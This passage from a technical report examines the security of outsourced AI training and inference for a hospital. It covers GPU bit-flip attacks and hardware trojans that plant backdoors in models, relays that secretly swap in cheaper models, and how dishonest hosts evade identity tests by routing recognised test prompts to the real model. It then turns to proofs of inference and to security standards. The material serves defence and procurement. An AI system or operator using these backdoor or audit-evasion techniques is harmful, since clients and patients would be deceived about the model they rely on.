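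Lin and colleagues produced only eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, but SecurityWeek reported that a single flip reduced an image model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do this because some bits greatly affect the size of a stored number. In the common 16-bit format, for example, flipping one particular bit changes a weight of 0.5 to 32,768. The file on disk doesn't change, so its hash still matches, although running the model on a known test scan would quickly reveal damage this large.

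NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small faults (The Hacker News, 2025). In August 2026, members of the same research group disclosed GPUThor. According to CyberInsider (2026), it produces up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as the original attack, enough to overwhelm error correction on several workstation cards. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, more cautiously calls the attack partially effective.

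Attackers can also use bit flips to take over the host machine. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two independent attacks that gave the attacker full control of the host's main memory. Both work only if the IOMMU, a protection that limits which memory a device can reach, is off, which is the default in many machines' start-up settings. Turning it on doesn't stop every such attack, because the attack in *GPUBreach* (2026) took control of the host's CPU even with such protections in place. That attack also altered code on the GPU without obvious signs, so a test for broken weights could miss the change.

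These attacks worked on GDDR6, a type of graphics memory common in workstation cards. The GPUThor researchers found no bit flips in the newer GDDR7 or in HBM, the type used in data-centre GPUs such as the H100, according to TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. TNW adds that, by another outlet's account, the paper says an attacker could still gain extra privileges on the A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM, because it uses the same class of error correction. This seems to be inferred from the A100's design rather than demonstrated.

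The hospital can avoid most of this risk by renting unshared GPUs with HBM and turning on error correction and the IOMMU. A malicious package in its own software could still run the attack, but stealing the scans would usually be easier.

### Malicious circuits

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Warnecke and colleagues showed in *Evil from Within* that a trojan in a machine learning accelerator can contain a complete backdoor. The accelerator replaces a few of the model's weights as it runs, while the model file and all the software outside the chip remain clean. Hashes, signatures and code reviews would all miss the trojan. Attestation would miss it too, because it measures only software, and a chip with a trojan can still sign a valid report.

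Attackers can also target a chip's security functions. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) discusses processors that combine several small chips, called chiplets, often from different companies. Most proposals use one chiplet to check the others. An untrusted manufacturer could compromise that chiplet, and it can monitor too little of the system to detect every malicious chiplet.

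Although a client can't inspect circuits, it can compare outputs from different hardware. If the hospital also runs a sample of its daily scans on hardware from a different manufacturer, a trojan that changes a diagnosis should cause a disagreement whenever its trigger appears in the sample. The same comparison exposes a backdoor in a compiler, so the hospital can use one set of checks for both. It doesn't reveal a trojan that only leaks data.

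### From the laboratory to real attacks

The attacks described above are researchers' demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible but not how often anyone attempts it. TEE.fail came closest to real systems. Chuang and colleagues defeated the protections of BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month, and showed how a dishonest operator could profit without detection. They did not report an actual theft. The stolen LiteLLM release, by contrast, reached real users.

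The hospital should therefore deal with stolen passwords and malicious packages before it worries about interposers. But it can't infer much from a lack of known victims, because a victim would see nothing wrong. After copying the victim's memory, DDRop restores the original contents and leaves the attestation status unchanged.

If the hospital moves its model to attested servers at a large cloud company, it can mark the host's administrators as malicious instead of curious, but it still has to list physical attacks by the host as an accepted risk. The table compares this position with three others.

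| Whom the client trusts | Arrangement | Attacks left open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider entirely | Ordinary rented server | Administrators or intruders read the scans, copy the weights or swap the model; other customers attack shared hardware |
| The provider's building and the chip makers, but not the provider's administrators | Attested server on a list of machines in a known data centre | Flaws such as Mior; stolen attestation keys; leaks by the approved program; malicious circuits |
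| The chip makers, but not the provider's building | Attested server wherever the provider puts it | All of the above for attested servers, plus Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail, DDRop and diverted connections |
| Only its own machines and staff | Servers on the client's premises | Backdoors in the weights, design or toolchain; malicious packages; malicious circuits; dishonest staff and burglars |

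## Buying inference from a host or through an API

If the hospital group buys its transcript summaries through an API, it never has the model file, so it can't hash the weights, read the architecture or compile the model itself.

A customer that buys transcript summaries through an API needs to know whether the promised model wrote each summary, whether anyone altered the text on the way, and who can read the transcripts. Assurance on one point gives little assurance on the others, because a provider could run the right model and keep a copy of every transcript, or guard the transcripts well and run a cheaper model. A model owner that rents servers, as the hospital does for its X-ray model, needs to know whether the host can copy the weights.

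### Model substitution

A smaller or more heavily quantised model costs less to run, so a host that charges for the full one has a motive for model substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host may also divert requests to another model because the right one is busy. In both cases the hospital would still get a fluent summary, so fluency would not reveal the substitution.

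Resellers can also substitute a different model for the one they advertise. A relay forwards a client's request to a model and returns the answer, often for less than the developer charges. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial relays that help users get around high prices and regional restrictions. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They tested eight models at each of three relays, and in 11 of the 24 cases the answers matched a different model better than the advertised one. For instance, two relays sold access to GPT-5 but gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small model anyone can download.

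A model can pass an identity test and still perform worse than it does through the official API. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own API and about 37% through the relays, yet the identity test recognised it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. A substitute can also score close to the real model on some tests. A small Qwen model that seemed to stand in for GPT-4o mini at one relay scored 43% on a hard science test, against 45% for the real model, but only 3% against 14% on competition mathematics. The hospital therefore has to test both which model is answering and how well it summarises transcripts.

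### Testing which model answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents the best-known identity test, which compares the service's answers with those of a reference copy that the client trusts. If the weights are downloadable, the client can run the reference itself. For a closed model, the only reference is usually the developer's own API, so the test can detect a dishonest relay but not a dishonest developer.

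The client sends the same prompts to both, several times each, because a language model usually words its answer differently each time. It then calculates

D = a + b − 2c

where a is the average number of positions at which two reference answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word), b is the same average for two of the service's answers, and c is the average for one answer from each. If both run the same model with the same settings, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. With a = 12, b = 13 and c = 10, D is 12 + 13 − 20 = 5.

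To find out whether chance could explain a D of 5, the client mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random and recalculates D. It does this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 5 or more, it concludes that the two sources differ.

Gao and colleagues' test used about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, or 250 requests. Its median detection rate was 77% for quantised or watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but it detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial offers of Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each, and the test flagged 11 as different from Meta's released weights. Chance would explain one or two of these. The test doesn't show whether the remaining differences came from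 undisclosed quantisation, a watermark or faulty settings.

More recent tests use prompts chosen to tell models apart. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. An audit with five such prompts and 50 answers to each cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models in the paper's cost analysis. In trials where the service swapped the model for either every request or none, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. That rate doesn't apply to relays that mix models. For some models, even a minor change of settings made the test reject a relay that was serving the right model.

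In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked 25 factual and reasoning questions, five times each, that these models usually answer correctly and cheaper ones often miss. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price differed in accuracy from the official version of at least one model, as did two of the other ten. The gap between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), so a client can't take a normal price as evidence of honest service.

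The researchers also simulated relays that replace only some answers. When a quarter of the answers came from Claude Haiku 4.5 or GLM-4.5-Flash, the test always flagged the relay. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, replaced a quarter of Astra's answers, the test flagged the relay 4% of the time. This rose to 78% when Luna replaced half. These rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen the questions using the same substitute models.

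| Test | Requests per audit | Detection rate | A way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | 77% (median) for quantised or watermarked models | Replace only a fifth of the answers |
| Miao and colleagues | 250, plus 5,000 once for the reference | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for four models | Recognise the five prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | 125 | 4–100% when a quarter of the answers are replaced | Use a closely related model |

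### How a dishonest host passes

Cai and colleagues tried the test by Gao and colleagues on a host that uses a substitute model for only some of its answers. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised version of a 70-billion-parameter model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate for an honest host. For smaller models, it did little better even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. These results are much worse than the test's median detection rate of 77%, which covers a wider range of changes, including watermarks and 4-bit models.

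A host can also evade tests by recognising well-known benchmark questions or repeated prompts, sending those to the real model, and sending all other requests to the cheap one. Asking the model its name is an even weaker test, because the host can add a hidden instruction that tells the model what to reply.

Cai and colleagues found that the strongest evidence in ordinary API output was log probabilities, which some APIs return to show the probability the model assigned to each token. These values change noticeably when the weights change. But the client needs its own copy of the model for comparison, and the host can stop supplying the values. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test works reliably against a determined host.

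The hospital can make evasion harder by disguising its tests as ordinary work. It could invent 25 transcripts and mix them with the real ones over several weeks, so that the host doesn't see a burst of repeated prompts. This doesn't help much against a host that cheats rarely. If the group sends 200 transcripts a day and the host diverts 5% of them to a cheaper model, that model writes ten summaries a day. At 10%, the lowest share Wu and colleagues simulated, their test missed about half the cases when Claude Haiku 4.5 or GLM-4.5-Flash replaced Astra, and every case when GPT-6 Luna did.

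### Altered requests and answers

A relay can run the right model and still change the text. Standard internet encryption protects a request only as far as the relay, which decrypts it before passing it on. Wu and colleagues found no planted malicious content in 3,332 answers to harmless coding and set-up questions. However, four relays returned tool calls (instructions for the client's software to take an action, such as a search) even though the requests had forbidden them. The client's software should therefore enforce such limits itself.

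Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the developer's API did for identical requests. The relays may have added hidden instructions or inflated the count, and the client can't tell which from the bill. The developer could solve part of this problem by signing each answer together with the request it received. A relay then couldn't change either without the client noticing, though the signature wouldn't protect the client from the developer itself.

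A client that has the weights can check a host by recomputing a random sample of its answers. As with spot checks on training, this works well against frequent cheating but poorly against rare cheating. Rounding differences make the answers harder to compare here too. Cai and colleagues ran 100 prompts through several services and through their own copies of two models, with random word choice turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly.

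The comparison therefore has to be approximate. In TOPLOC, the host supplies a compact record of the model's intermediate values, and a client with the same weights checks whether its own values are close enough. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require the client to hold the weights. The host commits to all its intermediate values, and the client asks to see a few connected ones and checks that they fit together. The client's check took 12 milliseconds, but it can miss alterations to values the client didn't ask to see.

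For the X-ray model, the hospital may already be recomputing every answer to check the conversion.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof covers the whole calculation. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, the host proves that the committed weights produced the output from the given prompt. Proofs of training use the same method. A zero-knowledge version also hides the weights.

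Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that DeepProve, which runs on ordinary processors, took 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a model of under a billion parameters.

Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, partly to counter routing services that secretly swap models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the code is public and that proving costs 70–95 times as much as inference. The other system is Sable, by Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares the two systems, so the comparison comes from a competitor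 of FlashProve.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters, all used |
| Speed on one GPU | About 111 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Longest text in the tests | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token of the answer | Every token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops |
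| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | About 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |

FlashProve's default coverage matters more for a contract than its speed. A proof normally shows that the committed model would choose one particular token as the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but against a looser standard. An answer that the host has cut short still passes. In the hospital's case, the missing end could be the line about allergies. Sable would catch this, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model completely. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

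Proofs are no longer prohibitively expensive. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If each transcript and its summary fit into that length, proofs for 200 summaries a day would cost about $13 and occupy one GPU for five hours. A client could also demand proofs for a random sample of the answers, chosen after the host has delivered them.

Both systems replace the model's rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the same most likely next token as the original at 86% of positions. The proof applies only if the host serves the whole-number version, and the client has to run its acceptance tests on that version. As with training, a backdoored model can still come with valid proofs, and the host reads every transcript.

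### Who can read the inputs, and who can copy the weights

None of these tests can show whether a provider keeps the transcripts, because storing them does not change the answers. The client can rely on a contract or ask for confidential inference, which runs the model inside a trusted execution environment.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for three parties that don't trust one another: the model's owner, the client who supplies the data, and the host. It assumes that an attacker controls every machine and network outside the protected environment. The owner stores the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to a program that passes attestation.

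Secrecy for the client's data and secrecy for the weights are separate features of the design, and a service can offer either without the other. The hospital should ask where the encryption of its transcripts ends. The host can't read the transcripts if only the protected program can decrypt them. If the host instead decrypts them on arrival and then forwards them to the protected program, it can read every transcript, even though the weights may be safe.

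The model's owner should ask who runs the key service. The host's own service is the most convenient choice, but the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights, as could an intruder who takes over the owner's cloud account. An owner that runs the key service on its own machine avoids this risk but has to build and defend the service. A third option is to run the service inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves. The owner also has to withdraw old versions of the program's access to the key. Otherwise, an attacker can start a version with a known flaw, obtain the key legitimately and exploit the flaw.

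The attestation is worth more to outsiders if they can inspect the code it covers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between code that only the owner and the host can read and code that is open to everyone. If only the owner and host can read the code, the hospital learns that an approved program is running but has to take their word that the program doesn't log transcripts. If the code is open, the hospital can have it reviewed, rebuild it and compare hashes.

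Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device encrypts a request only for servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple publishes the software images and the source code of some components for researchers to examine. The threat model includes Apple's own administrators and people who tamper with servers in transit or in the data centre. Apple aims to ensure that nobody can single out one user without attacking the whole system, though it doesn't promise that tampering is impossible. Apple designs the chips, owns the servers and writes the software, so a user who distrusts Apple as a company gains less than one who fears a rogue employee.

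Meta described a similar system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, in April 2025. Its threat model includes malicious insiders, suppliers and other users. Meta uses protected virtual machines and GPUs from outside manufacturers, which spreads trust among more companies but exposes the system to weaknesses in their chips. Meta said a third party would keep the log of approved software and researchers could examine the software images. Private Processing is one of the products affected by the flaw Sardar's team found in attested connections, so a sound threat model and open code did not prevent a mistake in how the parts fit together.

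The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is mainly for owners who send their weights to a customer's machines. The weights stay encrypted until the machine proves that it meets the owner's conditions, and the owner can withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But the public demonstration runs in one ordinary program with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. All 91 public checks pass, but they test the protocol's logic and none verifies a GPU's signature, so a buyer would need a separate test on the actual hardware. The standard also can't distinguish a genuine signing key from one that an attacker has extracted from a chip.

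| Design | Whom it guards against | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Owner, client and host, each against the others | All the program's code, if the parties choose to open it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's staff, intruders and people who tamper with servers | Software images, the public log and some source code |
| Meta's Private Processing | Insiders, suppliers and other users | Software images and a log kept by a third party |
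| Weight Custody Manifest | The customer or host that runs the model | The specification, the code library and tests with synthetic evidence |

### Changes after the client has tested the model

Even an honest provider can replace or adjust a hosted model after the hospital has approved it. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), a US federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in September 2026, and the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

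Pinning is the usual precaution. Some APIs let the client request a dated version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", instead of the newest one. This stops routine updates from reaching the hospital before it has tested them. But the client can't check the hash of a model behind an API, as it could with a downloaded file, so it has to trust the provider to serve the version requested. The version name may also not cover other things that affect the summaries, such as hidden instructions, content filters and the number format.

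The hospital can check the promise by retesting. When it approves the summariser, it saves the answers to its 250 test requests. Later it sends the same requests again and compares the new answers with the saved ones, using the test by Gao and colleagues. This works for closed models because the reference is the service's own earlier behaviour, but it can't detect whether the provider was already serving the wrong model when the hospital saved the first answers.

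Testing a relay once isn't enough. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11–18 days later, 7 of 35 relay-model combinations had gained or lost a flag. They didn't measure how often the verdict changes by chance, so some of these relays may not have changed anything.

Frequent retests also produce false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise two or three a year on an unchanged model. At 1%, the hospital would see about one every two years, but the test would miss more small changes. After an alarm, the hospital should rerun its acceptance test on real tasks, since a model can change its wording without leaving out more allergies. If a provider makes a harmful change just after a weekly test, the next test could be up to a week away.

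A client that downloads the weights and runs them on rented servers decides when to update them. It gives up some of that control if the weights come under a scheme like the Weight Custody Manifest, because the owner can withhold the key the next time the model starts.

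## What current standards and guidance require

The checks described so far come mostly from research papers, and the hospital's contractor may never have heard of them. A clause that cites a published standard is easier to negotiate, because the contractor can meet the standard once for all its customers. The hospital therefore needs to know how much of its threat model the published documents already cover. Five questions help it compare them:

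1. Does the document name outsourced design, training and inference?
2. Does it require a threat model?
3. Does it state which software the client has to trust, including compilers and random number generators?
4. Does it do the same for hardware?
5. Does it give a test that an assessor could apply, so that two assessors with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict?

### The European baseline standard

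ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is the closest thing to a general standard for AI security. ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises, issued the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a revised version as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

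European standards are not laws, but the EU links some of them to a regulation and presumes that a company that meets the standard also meets the matching part of the law. The Estonian standards body's entry for EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no directive or regulation. The hospital's contractor therefore has to follow the standard only if its contract or a regulator requires it. The UK government plans to bring its voluntary code of practice on the same subject into line with EN 304 223, according to Wired-Gov.

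The standard assigns duties by role. A "developer" creates or adapts a model, a "system operator" deploys it, and a "data custodian" controls the data. The contractor is a developer, while the hospital is the system operator and the custodian of its scans. The publisher of the base model is also a developer, but ETSI notes that some developer provisions are less applicable to open-source models. A company that only rents out GPUs has no clear role.

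In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a contractor can ignore every "should" and still claim to comply. Seven provisions deal most directly with outsourced work.

| Provision | Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-4 | External components, such as a downloaded base model | Assess the AI security risks and carry out due diligence | |
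| 5.1.2-7 | External providers | Carry out due diligence | Ensure that the provider follows the standard |
| 5.1.3-3 | Outside parties responsible for security risks in the operator's infrastructure | | Obtain assurance that they can deal with those risks |
| 5.2.2-6 | Cloud contracts | | Ensure that the contract supports the standard's infrastructure requirements |
| 5.2.3-2 | Models that are poorly documented or secured | Justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add safeguards and share the documentation with users | |
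| 5.2.3-3 | Released models that the organisation intends to use | Run the evaluations again | |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Model components supplied to others | Publish their hashes | |

Except for the requirement to publish hashes, the requirements in the table apply to the organisation that uses the outside work. The provisions meant to make a contractor or host meet the standard are only recommendations. The hospital must therefore investigate a contractor before hiring it, but may still hire one that does not follow the standard.

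The standard doesn't define due diligence either. One hospital might send its contractor a two-page questionnaire, while another might rerun 300 randomly chosen training steps. An assessor would have little basis for failing either hospital.

The provision on poorly documented models is more specific. If the hospital picked a base model whose publisher doesn't disclose the training data, it would have to record why (perhaps no other model was accurate enough), add safeguards and give its radiologists the documentation. This provision could affect many clients, since most downloads are now of models without disclosed and available training data.

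The provision's advice to run the evaluations again is sound, but it doesn't specify which file to evaluate. A hospital that tested the contractor's original weights and then quantised them could argue that it had complied. The tampered adapters made by Li, Zhu and colleagues pass that test because the tampering takes effect only after quantisation.

The duty to publish hashes is the easiest of the seven to assess, because anyone can recalculate a hash. Its stated purpose is to let others verify that the components are authentic, but a hash alone can't prove authenticity, and the standard doesn't require developers to sign their models.

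For the transcript summariser, which the hospital group buys through an API, the rules on updates matter more. A developer must notify system operators of security updates, and should help them evaluate other changes to a model, for instance by offering dated versions. An API company could therefore comply without announcing that it had switched to a cheaper model. The hospital group, as system operator, must tell its doctors before the model changes, but it can't do so if nobody has told it.

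#### Threat models and trust in EN 304 223

Developers and system operators must analyse the threats to their systems and repeat their threat modelling when a new setting creates a security risk. A developer that can't resolve a threat must tell the system operator about it. This duty helps clients because it requires contractors to disclose known weaknesses.

The standard gives less guidance on what the threat model should contain. It recommends covering data poisoning, model inversion (working out facts about the training data from the model's outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training set). It doesn't require the threat model to list the outside parties, what each can change, or what the client accepts without checking. A threat model could therefore follow the recommendation by covering these three attacks only as carried out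 by strangers, without mentioning the contractor.

The text also does not cover attestation, compilers or random numbers. It requires "secure software supply chain processes" without naming any, so the hospital could choose SLSA and model signing, or something much weaker. The hospital could take every step the standard names and still compile its X-ray model with the backdoored compiler from *ImpNet*.

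### ETSI's companion documents

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as TR 104 128, gives examples of how to meet each provision of the April 2025 specification. These can help a small contractor that has never done this work. But the guide is a technical report, and ETSI doesn't allow "shall" in technical reports, so its examples can't require a host to offer attestation.

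TS 104 216, on assessing conformance with EN 304 223, should answer the fifth question. EN 304 223 already refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating AI systems. In January 2026, Wired-Gov described TS 104 216 as still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Until it does, a certificate of compliance with EN 304 223 mostly reflects the issuer's judgement, so the hospital should ask to see the evidence behind any certificate.

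ETSI (2026) has published TS 104 008, a method for checking AI systems continuously instead of once a year, which would suit models that change often. However, an automated check needs a requirement precise enough to measure, and "carry out due diligence" is too vague.

#### A specification for the machines

*Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026), which ETSI (2026) announced in June, covers the host in more detail. It applies to data centres and smaller sites that train or run models. It is written for the designers of such platforms, so the hospital would use it mainly as a checklist when choosing a host.

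Several of its requirements are mandatory, and an assessor could check them on a real machine. A platform must have secure boot, which stops it from starting with unapproved software. The manufacturer must disable external debugging ports before the machine leaves the factory. The platform must also block remote logins with full administrator rights and prevent one customer from using the part of a GPU reserved for another.

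The measures that would protect the hospital from its host are mostly weaker:

- The platform *should* be able to verify a model's integrity before running it.
- It *should* protect the connection between the CPU and the GPU, by encryption, isolation or both.
- It *should* separate customers in hardware and not only in software.
- Remote attestation appears in the requirements only in an example of technology that can support secure boot.

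Secure boot cannot replace attestation because the host usually decides which software secure boot allows. A machine with secure boot may therefore start a program that copies every scan. Attestation would let the hospital check that program before sending anything.

An "informative" annex, which adds no requirements, describes how to set up a protected environment that spans the CPU and the GPU. The CPU's protected environment checks the GPU's and then notifies the platform's own management software. The procedure does not include a step where the client checks a signed report before releasing its data or keys.

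ETSI took the threat analysis behind the specification unchanged from its own 2023 report, which predates Battering RAM, TEE.fail and the other cheap attacks through memory slots. ETSI had already discussed trusted execution environments in a report on hardware (ETSI, 2022) before it wrote the baseline standard.

The platform should also offer to protect a model's bill of materials with a key that it holds, preferably in hardware. The trainer submits the record, and the platform returns proof that nobody has changed it since. This proof does not show whether the trainer described the training data truthfully. The requirements do not cover compilers or random number generators.

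### NIST's unfinished guidelines

NIST has two relevant projects, and neither had produced a full public draft by early December 2026.

The first, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary list of results that a security programme should achieve. The profile is a preliminary draft from December 2025, numbered IR 8596. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attackers who use AI. The hospital's X-ray model falls under the first part.

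Public comment on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reported that NIST expected to issue a full draft later that year. NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still offered only the preliminary draft, with the status "Reviewing Comments". Progress has been slow throughout, and *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) came out in August 2026, 16 months after the workshop it covers.

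#### The control overlays

The second project is likely to be more useful in a contract. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, each describing one safeguard, such as giving users only the access they need. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies do so voluntarily. An overlay adapts selected controls from the catalogue to a particular technology.

NIST published a concept paper for AI overlays in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the first overlay in January 2026. The outline, NIST (2026), is about "predictive AI", which includes classification models and so would include the X-ray model. It covers both models on an organisation's own premises and those a third party hosts in the cloud. Its two examples are predicting when machines will need repair and screening job applicants.

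The outline covers training, deployment and maintenance, but not design. NIST plans a separate volume for AI developers. A client that outsources training would probably need both, one for its own duties and one for its contractor's.

Each control would come with a note on the stages it applies to, advice on adapting it to AI, and the attacks it addresses, taken from NIST's taxonomy. It would also have a field for assumptions, such as that the organisation already has a related control in place. This field is the closest any of these documents comes to recording trust assumptions, but it isn't meant for ones such as the client's trust in a compiler or chip manufacturer.

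NIST's proposed controls include threat modelling by developers, provenance, the authenticity of components, and the integrity of software and firmware. None is specifically about attestation, compilers or random number generators. The list includes differential privacy but no control for the random number generator that produces its noise. NIST describes the list as incomplete and has asked for suggestions, so a client that wants the missing controls could propose them.

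NIST assumes in the outline that the AI system has a "moderate" impact, meaning that a breach could cause serious harm. That assumption would not suit the hospital. A tampered model that pushed a patient with a collapsed lung to the back of the queue could cause a death, and NIST's "high" category covers severe or catastrophic harm, including loss of life. The hospital should probably start from the stricter controls for that category. NIST intends to reconsider the assumption.

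In the outline, NIST said it would release drafts of the introductory volume and the volume on predictive AI by the third quarter of the US government's 2026 fiscal year (April to June 2026). In early December the project page listed neither draft. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

Clients may also have trouble finding the project because it has a new name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so on 20 October NIST renamed the overlays from COSAiS to COSIS. The page is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Older documents keep their original titles. A contract should therefore cite NIST documents by number and date. The planned number for the predictive AI overlay is IR 8605A.

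#### SP 800-218A

NIST published a finished document on secure AI development, SP 800-218A, in July 2024. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, SP 800-218A identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and good practices for protecting them. It is voluntary and covers generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could also be dangerous. It is therefore relevant to the company that makes the transcript summariser's language model, but not to a chest X-ray classifier.

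NIST wants to link the practices in SP 800-218A to individual controls in SP 800-53, but has said this depends on resources. Such a link would help assessors, because NIST already publishes assessment procedures for those controls.

### Advice from security agencies

Security agencies issued guidance on AI systems from outside suppliers before the standards bodies finished their work. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partners published advice on deploying and operating externally developed AI systems, which CISA announced in *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). A client that doesn't trust its trainer needs advice that starts earlier, before it hands over any data.

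The most relevant guidance of this kind began with the Australian Signals Directorate, the parent agency of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, whose list of supply-chain components the hospital compared with its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) first appeared in October 2025 as a national publication. Seven foreign agencies, including the NSA and the national cyber security centres of the UK, Canada and New Zealand, backed a revised edition published on 6 March 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is the New Zealand copy of the joint text.

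This guidance answers the first question most clearly. It covers arrangements from in-house development to "entirely outsourcing an AI system where an organisation only provides the training data", which is close to the hospital's arrangement. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which summarises the revisions, lists new sections on assessing the supply chain, revising risk management, quarantining outside data and testing a model's performance. The section on risk management recommends threat modelling.

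Several recommendations could go almost directly into a contract. The client should:

- require a bill of materials for the AI system and its software
- keep a register of the model versions it has tested and approved
- test outside data on an isolated system before using it
- restrict the provider's use of its data for training
- obtain the right to audit the provider.

The last two matter most for the hospital. A right to audit gives it a legal basis to demand training logs and rerun some of the steps. Without that right, the contractor could refuse, and the hospital could not use the methods for checking training.

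The guidance also lists a question for each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" These are good questions for a first meeting with a supplier, but the guidance doesn't define a satisfactory answer, so an assessor can't use it to judge the supplier's responses.

NCSC-NZ lists compression and fine-tuning among the techniques that can reduce the risk from malicious changes to a model, but neither is a safeguard by itself. They may damage malware hidden in the weights. However, Egashira and colleagues showed that quantisation, a form of compression, can activate harmful behaviour, and the backdoor in *BadNets* partly survived fine-tuning. The hospital should compress or fine-tune a model when it has a reason to, and then test the result.

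The section on reproducible builds is too optimistic for a similar reason. It suggests that a client could build a model from its components and confirm the result with a checksum. This works well for ordinary software, but it works for a trained model only if the client can repeat the training exactly.

The guidance on hardware treats AI systems much like other computers. It recommends signed drivers and firmware, a verified boot process, and separate networks for administrators. It mentions the extra software that comes with GPUs, but not attestation or trusted execution environments. It covers software integrity in general but does not mention compilers or random number generators as risks.

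This guidance is not binding. The agencies present it as general advice and leave each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise. A recommendation becomes enforceable only when a client puts it into a contract, where it needs more precise wording. For example, a clause stating "The contractor shall supply a bill of materials" should at least name the format and the required contents.

### The EU AI Act and its supporting standards

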